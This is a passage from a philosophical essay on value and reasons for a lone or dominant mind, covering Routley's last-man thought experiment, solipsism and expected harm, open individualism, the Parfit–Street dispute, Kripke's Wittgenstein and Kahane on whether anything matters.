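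Kant thought that wantonly destroying beautiful nature breaches a duty to oneself, and a mind could have that duty without ever meeting anyone. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he explained that such destructiveness weakens our disposition to love something without wanting to use it, a disposition that is not itself moral but prepares us for morality. A lone mind with years ahead of it could damage itself this way by smashing crystals every afternoon. But a mind that will die an hour before the fire has no future character to spoil. A Kantian could say that setting the device already shows a bad disposition, but not that the act is wrong because the mind harms itself.

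Hill describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree, cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill asks what sort of person would do that, rather than which right the man violated. He compares the man to a grandson who waits for his inheritance with mock devotion and, when his grandmother dies, secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may do no harm, but we think less of the grandson. Hill suggests that, in the same way, people who are indifferent to nature often lack traits that are a natural basis for humility, gratitude and accepting themselves as natural creatures.

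Hill imagines a critic who enjoys hiking and wildflowers but thinks that once nobody is left to enjoy the plants, "we might as well blow up all plant life as well". Hill replies that people who take joy in something tend to cherish it, as they do mementos, and want it to survive for its own sake. Someone ready to blow up the redwoods once nobody could enjoy them would lack this tendency, and might also be slow to feel grateful to people.

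Hill says these connections are psychological and have exceptions, and he does not claim to have shown that indifference to nature is blameworthy. They also link how people treat nature to how they treat one another, so most of them don't hold when there is only one mind. A mind that has never had friends can't be ungrateful to them, for example. But it could still refuse to accept what it is, or feel nothing for a place that had given it years of pleasure, and we might find it cold.

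Coldness towards a canyon may not be a defect, however, because indifference seems to be a fault only when its object deserves better. The grandson's contempt is for his grandmother, whereas few people would think badly of someone who kicked over his own sandcastle on an empty beach. Hill recognises this problem when he discusses humility. His critic objects that if humility means recognising the importance of things, somebody must first show that nature is important. Hill answers that learning to value things for their own sake helps people to overcome self-importance. That is a reason to encourage people to love nature, but it gives a lone mind on its last day very little reason to leave the canyon alone.

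The Ethics Centre objects to explanations of this kind. It argues that bullying is wrong because it makes someone suffer, not because it makes the bully a bad person: "It's not all about you!" This objection is strong when someone mistreats a dog, but weaker when someone damages a canyon, because a canyon can't suffer.

### The visitor who is not there

A world that nobody sees is hard to imagine, because imagining it usually means picturing it. Moore's heap of filth contains whatever disgusts us most, and we react to it as if we were standing next to it. The comparison would be fairer if the two worlds differed only in ways we had no feelings about, but then probably nobody would prefer one to the other.

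We may also fail to believe what the story stipulates about the future. Lan and colleagues told half their participants that humans had depended on nature before the war, and the other half that by then they no longer did. The average ratings were almost identical, at 5.37 and 5.39. But participants' beliefs about how far humans depend on nature in real life did predict their ratings. The researchers had asked about those beliefs because people sometimes judge a story by what they think is true of the real world, whatever the story stipulates. The result fits that suspicion, though people who love nature may simply be more likely to say that we depend on it. If readers judge the last man's case by their own beliefs about nature, they may also allow for the possibility of later visitors.

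Routley tentatively proposed amending the freedom principle to also forbid acts that would harm other people if they were placed in the environment. This would protect the canyon even though nobody will come, but Routley thought the amendment "none too adequate". One difficulty is that we can imagine visitors of any kind. Some would be sorry to find the canyon gone, while others would be safer without its crystals to trip on.

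Stanley Benn tried to remove the audience by imagining that every person was certain to be destroyed next Christmas Day. He thought anyone who cared about art would have additional cause for regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same moment. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Those who do share it care about art now and can regret the loss in advance. The notes *Thomas Hill, Finding Value in Nature* attribute to Hill a later view that allows for such regret. On this view, we can value a redwood grove for its own sake, even in a future without human beings, without believing in values that exist independently. A lone mind could value its canyon in the same way and would then have a reason to spare it. If it did not value the canyon, our valuing it would be a poor reason for the mind to change its view.

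### A canyon and a toothache

Suppose we remove the animals, the malice, the interests of plants, the effects on the mind's later character and every possible visitor. The dying mind must press one of two buttons. The first leaves the canyon as it is, and the second turns it into slag. The mind loses nothing by pressing either.

I expect many people would still choose the first button. There is some reason to do so even if we are unsure what the canyon is worth. Pho and Thompson (2023), in *Saving the Last Person from Radical Scepticism*, reply to Toby Svoboda, who argues that we can never have evidence that anything in non-human nature has intrinsic value. They answer that his argument leaves us uncertain at most, and that we have reason to believe some natural things would have intrinsic value if anything does. If the canyon might be worth something and the slag almost certainly isn't,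 the first button is the better choice.

Suppose that pressing the first button also gives the mind an hour of toothache. It would be hard to tell the mind that it must endure the pain for crystals that nobody will ever see, but if it chose to, we might admire it or at least understand. We would expect these judgments if the canyon's beauty gave the mind only a *justifying reason*, one that makes it rational to spare the canyon without making it irrational to decline. Routley wanted much more than that, since he thought that the last man acts impermissibly.

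A defender of the early Moore can say that an hour of toothache outweighs a small duty to spare the canyon, and that the duty remains when sparing it requires no sacrifice. The example doesn't rule this out. But the judgment that the last man does wrong seemed firm when he was killing animals, possibly for fun, and it is much less firm without the animals. If the lone mind still does wrong by pressing the second button, the wrong is slight, and we can't explain it by pointing to a victim or a bad consequence for anyone.

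## What if other minds are an illusion, or all minds are really one?

A mind could be the only conscious being and still seem to have company. The people around it might feel nothing, however well they talk. Or everyone might have feelings, but all those feelings might belong to a single subject who, in each body, believes it is her only one.

In its strongest form, *solipsism* is the view that only one's own mind exists. *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism* raises a milder doubt, that others might appear sentient but have no mental life. Even the milder doubt matters morally, because a body without a mind cannot suffer. Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015), in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, describe three experiments against the strong version. In one, Schwitzgebel keeps losing at chess, which suggests that something exists that plays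 better than he does. The milder doubt is harder to remove, because whatever beat him could have done so without feeling anything.

### A thousand apparent victims

Suppose a mind is 99 per cent confident that it is alone. It can press a button that spares it one unit of pain and inflicts one unit on each of 1,000 apparent people. If they are real, the harm is 1,000 units, and the mind gives that a probability of 1 per cent, so the expected harm is:

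0.01 × 1,000 × 1 = 10 units

The gain is only 1 unit, so pressing the button is a bad bet unless the mind puts the chance that its victims are real below 1 in 1,000. By the same reasoning, a demolition crew that is 99 per cent sure a building is empty should still check it before blowing it up.

Few people doubt the existence of other minds as much as the mind in the example does. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2017) defends giving about 1 per cent credence to all radically sceptical possibilities combined, and solipsism is only one of them. If it is wrong even for the mind in the example to ignore others, it is certainly wrong for a person with ordinary philosophical doubts.

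In the forum post *Weighing in solipsism*, LNE (2023) asked whether someone who gives solipsism a 50 per cent chance should spend half their effort on themselves. Michael St Jules replied that this depends on the kind of doubt. If the doubt is purely about the facts, it could be better to help 40 possible others than oneself even at 95 per cent credence in solipsism, since the expected number of others helped is 5 per cent of 40, or 2. If the doubt is partly about whether other people's welfare counts, we need a way to compare the stakes under different moral views, and one proposal is to divide resources between the views in proportion to one's credence in each.

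### Objections to multiplying

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the apparent people are all real, and otherwise none are, there is a 99 per cent chance that pressing the button hurts nobody. If each instead has a separate 1 per cent chance of being real, there will probably be about ten real victims, and the chance of there being none is about 1 in 23,000. The expected harm is 10 units in both cases, but someone who dislikes making sacrifices that will almost certainly do no good could press the button in the first case and refuse in the second.

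Multiplying also seems to give tiny probabilities too much influence. On this approach, a mind facing a trillion apparent victims should give up its one unit even if it thinks the chance that they are real is only one in a billion. Similarly, in Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", a stranger asks for your money and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. We could ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but then someone could justify a large risk by dividing it into many small ones. In any case, 1 per cent is not a tiny probability, and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

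Schwitzgebel suggests that some remote possibilities cancel out. A god might damn people for trying to fly, but an equally unlikely god might reward them for it. These possibilities cancel only because we have no more reason to believe in one god than in the other. A solipsist might say likewise that the
 apparent victims could secretly enjoy what the button does to them, and that this cancels the possibility that they suffer. But people who scream and pull away are much more likely to be suffering than enjoying themselves, if they feel anything at all.

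*Average utilitarianism*, the view that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare, faces a more serious problem. If the 1,000 victims are real, pressing the button lowers the average among 1,001 beings by almost one unit. If they are not, the mind is the only being, and pressing the button raises the average by a full unit. On this view, the mind should therefore press the button if it thinks the victims are probably not real, and adding more victims makes almost no difference.

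In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney (2021) argues that the problem affects even people who are nearly certain that others exist. In his example, Ava gives solipsism a one in a billion chance and believes that otherwise there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. Helping them raises the average by only 10⁻¹². Helping herself would raise it by a full unit if she were alone, so the expected gain is about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times more. Tarsney thinks we must reject such theories, combine them with a special theory of risk, or accept a new argument for selfishness.

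*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* replies with the self-indication assumption, on which your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain. This makes solipsism less likely by the same enormous factor that made it so influential. But the assumption also seems to make us certain that there are infinitely many people, in which case nobody could affect the average. It is simpler to give up averaging, since even without considering solipsism, it is a mistake to treat relieving each person's pain as less important because there are more other people.

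The last objection is that multiplying is a poor way to treat a person. If the 1,000 victims are real, each has a full complaint against the mind that hurt them, not a hundredth of one. Schwitzgebel imagines telling his seriously ill father, "I think there's a 99.8% chance that you exist", and feels this would distance them from each other. He suggests the remark is disrespectful because the speaker treats only his own existence as beyond doubt. This is a reason to let doubts about other minds affect our conduct even less than their probability suggests, so it does not excuse pressing the button.

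### One subject in every body

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that we are all fundamentally one, and used this to explain compassion. In *The Basis of Morality*, he held that an act has moral worth only if its motive is someone else's good. He therefore had to explain how another person's pain can move me as directly as my own when I don't feel it in my body.

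Schopenhauer answered that space and time divide a single reality into what look like separate individuals. A compassionate person sees through this division, at least dimly, and recognises himself in the sufferer. *O fenômeno da compaixão na ética de Arthur Schopenhauer* (2022) treats compassion as the motive in his ethics and the Sanskrit formula *tat tvam asi*, "you are that", as its foundation.

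The claim that all minds are one may undermine compassion as a moral motive, though. If your pain is mine, then I relieve it for my own sake, and Schopenhauer thought that self-interested acts have no moral worth. He could reply that the compassionate person never thinks of relieving it as a benefit to himself. But then his reason for helping is the other person's suffering, and the hidden unity only explains how that suffering can move him.

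In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) argues that there is only one subject, without relying on Schopenhauer's metaphysics. In his thought experiment, a scientist puts your brain at one end of a table and an exact duplicate at the other, and gives both the same stimulation. He then swaps matching quarters of the two brains, one pair at a time. After each swap, it seems that you stay where you are. But after the fourth, all the matter of your brain is at the other end, just as if he had picked up the two brains and exchanged them, in which case we would have said that you moved. Zuboff concludes that there was only ever one subject, present in both brains, as a single novel is present in two copies of *Huckleberry Finn*.

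That covers exact duplicates, but not you and your neighbour. Zuboff therefore supposes that you had been born with one atom or one memory different. You would still have existed, just as fully. The same is true after each further small change, until the body and mind belong to someone else. He denies that this is like removing grains from a heap, because an experience is either yours or it isn't. Many opponents doubt that the distinction is so sharp.

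He also has a statistical argument. About 200 million sperm competed at your conception, and on the usual view you exist only because the right one won, both then and at the conception of each of your ancestors. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence needed no luck. Zuboff compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up, which is good evidence that they are double-headed. A critic can reply that nobody was waiting beforehand to be born. Someone was likely to be born, and whoever it was could have marvelled at the same odds. Zuboff thinks the outcome remains incredible from your own point of view, even if it is unremarkable to everyone else.

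Kolak, in *I Am You* (2004), calls the one-subject view *open individualism*. He sees two alternatives to the ordinary view of persons. Either you are everyone, or no one lasts through time as the same person in the sense we normally suppose. He calls the second alternative *empty individualism* and associates it with Buddha, David Hume and Derek Parfit. So even if puzzles about swapping brains refute the ordinary view, they do not establish that we are all one, since it could also be that there are no lasting selves.

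### Does ethics need distinct persons?

Kolak believes that the one-subject view provides a foundation for a global ethics. The American philosopher Arthur Danto drew nearly the opposite conclusion about mystical traditions in *Mysticism and Morality* (1972). He argued that morality is about how people should treat one another, so it has no subject matter if there are no distinct people. He added that rising above all distinctions includes rising above the distinction between right and wrong.

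Wainwright (1976), in *Morality and Mysticism*, rejects both this argument and its opposite. W. T. Stace had held that mystics discover the identity of all selves, which justifies altruism. Wainwright suggests that mystical consciousness has no important logical or epistemic links to morality, so it neither supports morality nor undercuts it. Danto (1976), in *Ethical Theory and Mystical Experience*, replied that a mystical insight would spread through the rest of a person's experience and transform it in ways that have moral connotations.

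Danto is probably right that such an insight would change people, but that is a claim about psychology. A mystic might become gentler, or might stop caring about anyone's troubles, including his own. Wainwright's reply is also limited, because it concerns what follows from experiencing unity, while Zuboff claims that the unity is real whether or not anybody experiences it.

If all minds are really one, Danto's objection applies to some parts of morality and not others. A toothache would hurt just as much, so there would still be reason to stop it. But no one could owe anything to anyone else, and every duty would be a duty to oneself, with all the difficulties that involves. Zuboff accepts much of this. He thinks that individual rights rest on a mistake, and that retribution makes no sense if the criminal and the victim are the same subject. In his view, we should care equally about all sentient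 beings, but this would be a wider form of self-interest, so altruism would be impossible. He still takes people's wishes as individuals into account, because the illusion of being separate affects how happy they are.

### Anna, Ben and the dentist

The most important practical change concerns trade-offs. It is sensible for Anna to let a dentist hurt her for three hours to spare herself five hours of worse toothache next month. Now suppose we could spare Ben those five hours of toothache by hurting Anna for three, and Anna refuses. The amounts of pain are the same, but most people see a great difference between the two cases because Anna would not benefit in the second.

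Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, thought that utilitarians overlook this difference. A prudent person accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and utilitarians likewise let a society accept losses for some people in return for larger gains for others. Rawls traced this reasoning to the idea of an impartial spectator, who treats everyone's desires as his own and satisfies as many as possible, which fuses many persons into one. "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons", he wrote, and philosophers now call that distinction the *separateness of persons*. Robert Nozick argued that a person we sacrifice for others gets no good in return that outweighs the loss, and "his is the only life he has".

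If Anna and Ben are one subject, hurting Anna for Ben's sake is like a visit to the dentist, because the same subject suffers for three hours and avoids five hours of suffering. Rawls held that the right principle for anything depends on its nature, and that a plurality of distinct persons is essential to human societies. If there were only one subject, his argument would lose that second premise.

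But utilitarians need not believe in a single subject. In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out that most people accept taxing the rich to help the poor, which imposes a cost on some to benefit others. They also imagine Connie, who has enough antidote to save one of two poison victims and feels as indifferent about which to save as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They think she makes a deep mistake, and that a utilitarian should value each victim separately and feel torn. On the one-subject view, it is harder to say what Connie gets wrong, because she would be choosing which of two equally good stretches of her own life to lose.

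An example in *Moral borders* (Kolak 2004) fits this worry. You do not infringe Kolak's rights if you wake him from a nap as his canoe drifts towards Niagara Falls, but you do if you kill him for his seat on a park bench. Normally, we would say that you wake him for his own good and kill him for yours. If you and he are the same person, that difference disappears. Killing him would still be a terrible choice, because a life is worth far more than a seat, but a larger gain could make it a good one.

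That should make anyone cautious about acting on the view. Anna refuses the pain and Ben begs for relief, and on Zuboff's account the same subject does both. It is not obvious why its plea as Ben should override its refusal as Anna. If the view is false, Anna gets no compensation, so a powerful mind that was 90 per cent sure of the view would still be taking a 10 per cent chance of simply using her.

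### Feeling every pain from within

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, expects a "full-spectrum" superintelligence to be able to enter all possible first-person perspectives, which would let it weigh them impartially and act accordingly. He admits that this involves many contestable assumptions, and that being better at taking others' perspectives does not guarantee better conduct. For example, people have become more concerned about animals, but factory farming has continued to grow.

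Pearce's superintelligence closely resembles Rawls's impartial spectator, and it would need a way to combine the perspectives it had access to. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones is in severe pain in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that many people are enjoying. A mind with access to every perspective would know exactly how bad the pain is for Jones and how good the match is for each viewer. It could take everyone's perspective into account in different ways. It could add up the pleasures and, with enough viewers, leave him there. Or it could follow Thomas Nagel's suggestion, look for the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable, and rescue him.

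Whether the mind would care at all depends on what "access" means. If access is only a very accurate understanding of Jones's pain, the mind might not be moved. A skilled torturer also needs to understand pain. And if the orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a mind could understand everything about suffering and want something else.

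Suppose instead that the mind literally feels what Jones feels. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but do not mind it, so perhaps the sensation alone would not move the mind. But Jones does mind his pain, so a mind that felt it without minding would not have his perspective. If it had all of that perspective, including his desperate wish for the pain to stop, it is hard to see how it could be unmoved while the experience lasted.

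The mind could still stop the experience without helping Jones. If it is a separate being, it can end its own pain by breaking the connection, just as someone can turn off a distressing news report. To prefer rescuing him, it must already care about pain that it does not feel. If Zuboff is right, breaking the connection achieves much less, because the same subject would still be suffering as Jones in the transmitter room. But the mind would have to believe this, and still care about its suffering there once it no longer felt it.

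## Can anything be morally true if it matters to no one?

A young Swiss student read Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger* while staying with the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare and became convinced that nothing matters. Hare (1972) writes in *‘Nothing Matters’* that the student had been cheerful and energetic until then. One morning he asked for cigarettes, although he had not smoked before, and smoked them one after another in his room. He hurried down for meals and said nothing during them.

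Hare responded by asking him what the word "matters" is for. Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, quotes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. When we say that something matters, we express concern about it.
2. Concern is always somebody's concern.
3. So whenever someone says that something matters, we can ask whose concern it is.

The student admitted that he was concerned about many things, so he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered to him. According to Hare, that ended the crisis.

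Hare thought that grammar can mislead us here. As Westphal (2020) explains, "My wife matters" looks like "My wife chatters", but chattering is something she does and mattering isn't. If the student had looked for things engaged in an activity called mattering and found none, he would not have discovered that the world lacks anything.

Hare makes a good point about the word "matters", but it doesn't tell us whether our concerns are ever misplaced. A man might worry all day about whether his shoelaces are the same length and ignore a lump in his neck. Hare can say the lump matters to the man because he wants to stay alive. But we can also ask whether the things the man wants for their own sake deserve his concern, and the student may have been asking that.

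Kahane describes three views of what went wrong. Hare thought the student had made a mistake about language. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit thought the student understood the language but was wrong about the world, because some things, such as suffering, really matter. The third possibility is that Parfit is right about the language and Hare is right about the world. Then to matter is to matter objectively, and nothing matters objectively, so nothing matters. Kahane observes that few philosophers accept both premises, but there are serious arguments for each.

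If Parfit is right, a lone mind that doesn't care about the pain it will feel next year has missed a fact. If Hare is right, we and the mind have conflicting attitudes to that pain, but neither of us has missed a fact.

### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit (2001) held that facts give us reasons, whether or not we know them. If a canal is frozen and I haven't noticed, I have a reason not to jump in, though it can't move me. *Subjectivists*, who think that our reasons depend on what we want, can agree. I don't want to break my legs, so the ice gives me a reason. But Parfit also thought that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. His argument has this form:

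1. If all reasons depend on what we want, then a well-informed and consistent person who doesn't care about future agony has no reason to avoid it.
2. Everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.
3. So not all reasons depend on what we want.

To support the second premise, Parfit described a man with *future-Tuesday indifference* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This man cares equally about every part of his future except its Tuesdays. He doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, but when the day comes he minds it as much as anyone. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a slightly painful one next Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is just a name on the calendar. Most people find his preference irrational, even though he isn't mistaken about any of these facts.

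A subjectivist could reply that on Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, and that this future wish gives him a reason now. But he doesn't care now about the wishes he will have on Tuesday. If they give him a reason anyway, then not all of his reasons depend on what he wants when he chooses, and the subjectivist has conceded a good deal to Parfit.

However, the agony will matter enormously to the man on Tuesday, so the example does not show that something can matter while mattering to no one. It supports the claim that he can be wrong not to care now about something that will matter to him later. Korsgaard, who thinks that whatever is important is important to someone, could accept that. A counterexample to her view would have to involve agony that nobody minds even while feeling it, and it is doubtful that this would be agony.

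Parfit thought a great deal depended on this dispute. According to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of replies to him, he argued that if there are no objective truths about what we have reason to do, then nothing matters. Schroeder, in *What matters about metaethics?*, adds that the existence of such truths was not enough for Parfit, who thought that he and like-minded philosophers would have wasted much of their lives if these truths turned out to be reducible to truths of another kind. Others think less depends on it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing a mind-independent truth about what we ought to do would still not settle what to do.

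### Street's coherent eccentrics

The constructivist Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls characters like his *ideally coherent eccentrics*. Their values are strange but consistent with one another and with the facts. Street thinks such a being makes no mistake, because nothing outside its own values sets a standard for them.

Our reaction to the man depends partly on how we fill in the story. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, Street distinguishes two interpretations. On one, his preferences change at midnight and he regrets having arranged the operation. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, since on Monday he is planning to make himself suffer on Tuesday. We may well feel that something has gone wrong, but perhaps only because one self treats the other so badly.

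Suppose instead that his indifference lasts through Tuesday, so that he doesn't mind the operation while it is happening. Choosing Tuesday then seems no stranger than choosing a day when the anaesthetist is working.

A better test of Street's view is a man who hates the pain while it lasts but never wishes, even then, that he had chosen Wednesday. Parfit would say that he makes the same mistake every week. Street would say that he makes no mistake unless his other values commit him to caring, as they might if he also believed that the name of a day is never a good reason for anything. But we can stipulate that he has no such belief. We then have to decide whether it is harder to accept that this man makes no mistake or that some facts about reasons would hold whatever anyone valued.

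Street argues against such facts in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Creatures that minded injury and looked after their young left more descendants, so natural selection did much to shape what we value. Suppose there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If evolution had nothing to do with them, our values could match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If evolution led us towards them, we need some reason to think so, and Street finds none, because we can explain those creatures' survival without appealing to such truths. She concludes that nothing was valuable until living things began to value things.

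Parfit's side can answer that we don't need to appeal to evolution to know that agony is bad, since anyone who has been in agony can tell that it is. But a creature that evolved to avoid injury would find this obvious whether or not agony was bad independently of what creatures value. And as Kahane points out, if value is wholly independent of our attitudes, suffering might conceivably be a supreme good and scratching one's ear a great evil. Hardly anyone takes these possibilities seriously, but Street can explain why we needn't more easily than Parfit can.

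On Street's view, a lone mind that consistently doesn't care about the pain it will feel next year makes no mistake about what matters. It can still be wrong about how much the pain will hurt, what will cause it, and what its own values imply. Her view is harder to accept when there are other people to hurt, because a perfectly consistent Caligula who wanted above all to watch them suffer would be making no mistake either.

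### A good that can engage the person whose good it is

Railton (1986), in *Facts and Values*, takes a position between Parfit's and Street's, though about what is good for a person rather than what is morally right. He holds that something is good for a person only if that person would find it at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware of it. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) quotes the argument that a view without this requirement would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

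Hawkins gives the example of Samia, who writes for a newspaper. Writing gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained. She sees no value in it and does it only to make a living. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia as she is now, even if it is good for other people.

Railton distinguishes what is good for us from what we happen to want. In his test, as Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms* describes it, we imagine giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his situation. We then ask what this enhanced version of him, A+, would want A to want. For example, if A+ knew that A was allergic to nuts and would like painting, he might want A to stop wanting walnut cake and start wanting paintbrushes.

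A lone mind can be wrong about its own good even if its values are consistent. Suppose it spends every day counting crystals and has never made music. If it would love music, a fully informed version of it would want it to try, so it is wrong about its own good. This mistake doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion or on any value independent of the mind's own psychology.

Future pain is more difficult. Most beings that vividly imagined a month of severe pain would recoil from it, so by Railton's test they would be wrong not to care about it. But Parfit's man already knows what the pain will be like. If complete and vivid knowledge still left him indifferent, his A+ might not object to the operation on Tuesday.

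Hawkins offers a way around this by distinguishing goods a person has now from goods they could have later. On her view, something is good for you now only if you respond to it positively or have a continuing positive attitude to it, or would respond positively if you knew about it, in cases where you are unaware of it. But you need not be attracted to a good before you have it, and Hawkins thinks the best choice for someone may be one they don't see as good at all.

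The man would welcome relief on Tuesday, so relief can meet Hawkins's condition even though he cares nothing for it on Monday. Her condition is only a necessary one, so meeting it doesn't prove that relief is good for him, but it does remove one obstacle to that claim. The same reasoning applies to the lone mind and its pain next year. Railton and Hawkins can therefore accept that a lone mind may be badly wrong about its own good. Parfit and Street disagree about whether the mind also has a reason to pursue that good while it doesn't care about it.

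### Can a mind check itself?

Street and Railton both think that a lone mind can make mistakes. But a mind can make a mistake only if something can seem right to it without being right, and some philosophers doubt that this is possible for a lone mind.

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation and writes "S" whenever it comes back. If today's sensation seems the same as last week's, the diarist has nothing to check that impression against. Wittgenstein remarked that if whatever seems right to the diarist is right, we can't talk about "right" here.

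The lone mind faces a similar difficulty with its values. Suppose it has resolved never to accept severe pain for the sake of a trivial pleasure. Today it can have an hour of pleasure in exchange for a month of pain next year, and it decides that this pleasure isn't trivial. It may be applying its resolution correctly, or it may have changed what it means by "trivial" without noticing. If its present impression of what is trivial is the only test, it can never break the resolution, and there is no point in asking what its values commit it to.

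The American philosopher Saul Kripke found a more general problem in Wittgenstein. Suppose I have never added 57 and 68 before, and I answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" I always meant a function that gives 5 in this case and the ordinary sum in every other. My past answers fit that function as well as they fit addition. Recalling how I would have explained "plus" doesn't help, because I might have meant the words of the explanation in an equally unusual way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* states the general conclusion that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means.

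Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that people can add. On his view, we count people as adding when their answers agree well enough with ours, and we correct them when they don't. So we cannot say that an individual considered in isolation follows a rule. A castaway can still count as doing sums, because when we describe him as following rules, we take him into our community and apply our standards to him. We could presumably do the same for a lone mind, but the community would then consist of people who imagine its world and don't exist in it.

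Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, argues that if the sceptic's argument works against an individual, it also works against a community. A community has also worked out only a limited number of sums. Each member may mean a different bent rule by "plus", and their agreement so far may be luck. The members are related to one another as an individual is to his past selves, so if they may regard themselves as all following one rule, he may regard himself as still following the rule he followed yesterday.

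Agreement is a standard of correctness in some activities. If most of an orchestra is playing notes from a C major chord, a C sharp is wrong because it clashes with what the others are playing. But if everyone else suddenly said that 57 plus 68 is 5, I would still be right to say 125. A realist would say that, in the same way, I would still be right to call cruelty wrong if everyone else said it wasn't.

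Blackburn also discusses Michael Dummett's example of someone who has lived alone on an island since birth, finds a Rubik's cube on the beach, and learns to solve it. He can solve it whenever he likes, though perhaps only with the help of some diagrams. It is natural to say that he follows principles, and that this doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks, just as the existence of a tree on his island wouldn't.

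The man who keeps the diary seems different because he never does anything with what he writes. Blackburn suggests giving the diary a use, such as helping the man predict when his sensations will return or have more of the pleasant ones. His predictions will sometimes fail, and he will find that he has misclassified something. For someone with a project like this, the idea that whatever seems right is right is "ludicrous". *How Private Must an Objectionably Private Language Be?* defends Kripke against Blackburn, and takes an objectionably private language to be one whose only speaker never has any outside support or correction. A mind that had always been alone would be in that position.

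Blackburn's position seems stronger, at least for a mind that keeps records and makes plans. A lone mind can write down that an afternoon of counting crystals will satisfy it, notice that the counting bores it, and change its view of what is good for it. It can also review its decisions and find that it called one pleasure trivial on Monday and an identical one important on Thursday.

However, this kind of correction works only when something differs from what the mind expected, or when two of its judgments conflict. A mind that doesn't care about next year's pain may predict that pain exactly, hate it when it comes, and learn nothing new. If it was wrong not to care, as Parfit believes, it won't discover the mistake by keeping better records.

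### Living without value

The student's conclusion could still be true. Kahane argues that even if nothing had value and there were no reasons to do, want or feel anything, this could not be terrible news, because nothing would be bad, including the fact that nothing matters. He quotes Tess in Thomas Hardy's novel: "If all were only vanity, who would mind it?" There would be no reason for despair or suicide, and no reason to carry on cheerfully either.

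Kahane argues on psychological grounds that *believing* that nothing matters could still change a great deal. Someone who comes to believe there are no witches stops believing that her neighbour is one. Likewise, someone who really believed that nothing matters would stop believing that suffering matters, or friendship, or finishing a book. And when we decide that something is worthless, we usually stop caring about it. A person who comes to see no point in bird-watching is unlikely to keep getting up at dawn to do it. So someone who believed that nothing matters would probably stop caring about most of the things they now value.

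Kahane expects a few concerns to survive. Animals avoid pain, hunger and cold without any beliefs about value, and we probably would too. Our moral principles and long-term plans would be less likely to last. He describes patients with severe brain damage to show that a conscious being can lose even more. One, a formerly active professor of 60, would sit motionless in front of his doctor until someone asked him a question, and reported that he was thinking of nothing. Another recovered and explained that she hadn't talked because she had nothing to say and "nothing mattered". Kahane doesn't claim that a philosophical argument would have the same effect.

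These possibilities give him an argument like Pascal's wager, in which believing in God is the safer bet:

| | If nothing matters | If some things matter |
|---|---|---|
| We believe that some things matter | Neither good nor bad | We can respond to what matters |
| We believe that nothing matters | Neither good nor bad | We stop caring about much of what matters |

Believing that nothing matters could be disastrous if some things do, and we lose nothing by thinking that some things matter if we are wrong. Kahane concludes that we have reason to avoid believing that nothing matters even if the evidence for it is strong, and even to avoid finding out whether it is true.

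One objection is that some things might matter but our beliefs about which ones might be hopelessly wrong, so lying in bed could be better than acting on them. Kahane replies that he needs only the weak assumption that our beliefs about value are somewhat more likely to be broadly right than hopelessly wrong. That assumption is reasonable for anyone still trying to decide what to do.

Our concerns may not depend on our beliefs about value as much as Kahane thinks. Parents don't usually love a baby because they have concluded that it is valuable, and it is hard to imagine a metaethical argument making them stop caring about it. Hare's student doesn't fit the prediction very well either. He said nothing mattered but became miserable, which suggests he still cared a good deal. Kahane can say the student was confused or only half believed it. He makes a similar point about philosophers who say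 they are error theorists and live ordinary lives. Most of them, he says, deny only moral value, and someone can sincerely assert a radical view without really believing it.

Suppose a lone mind came to believe that nothing matters, and this affected it as Kahane predicts. It would still pull away from a flame, but it might no longer care about next year. On Parfit's view, next year's pain would matter as much as ever, and the mind would have stopped noticing a reason it still had. On Street's view, the mind's reasons came from its values, so by losing most of its values it would also have lost most of its reasons. Holding the belief would then have made it nearly true, because there would be no one else to whom anything mattered.

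## Would a greater mind that knew the moral truth care about it?

People often know what they ought to do and then do something else. It matters whether a far more intelligent mind could do the same, because if knowing right from wrong leads to good conduct, a mind that knew more about morality than we do would also behave better, and nobody would need the power to make it behave.

Suppose a dominant mind runs a hospital and gives Ida, a patient with kidney stones, a painkiller every few hours. An hour before her next dose, the mind learns for certain that nobody's suffering is a moral reason for anyone to do anything. Ida will still hurt as much as she did yesterday, and the mind loses nothing by treating her. Will it still give her the dose?

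### Does moral judgement bring motivation with it?

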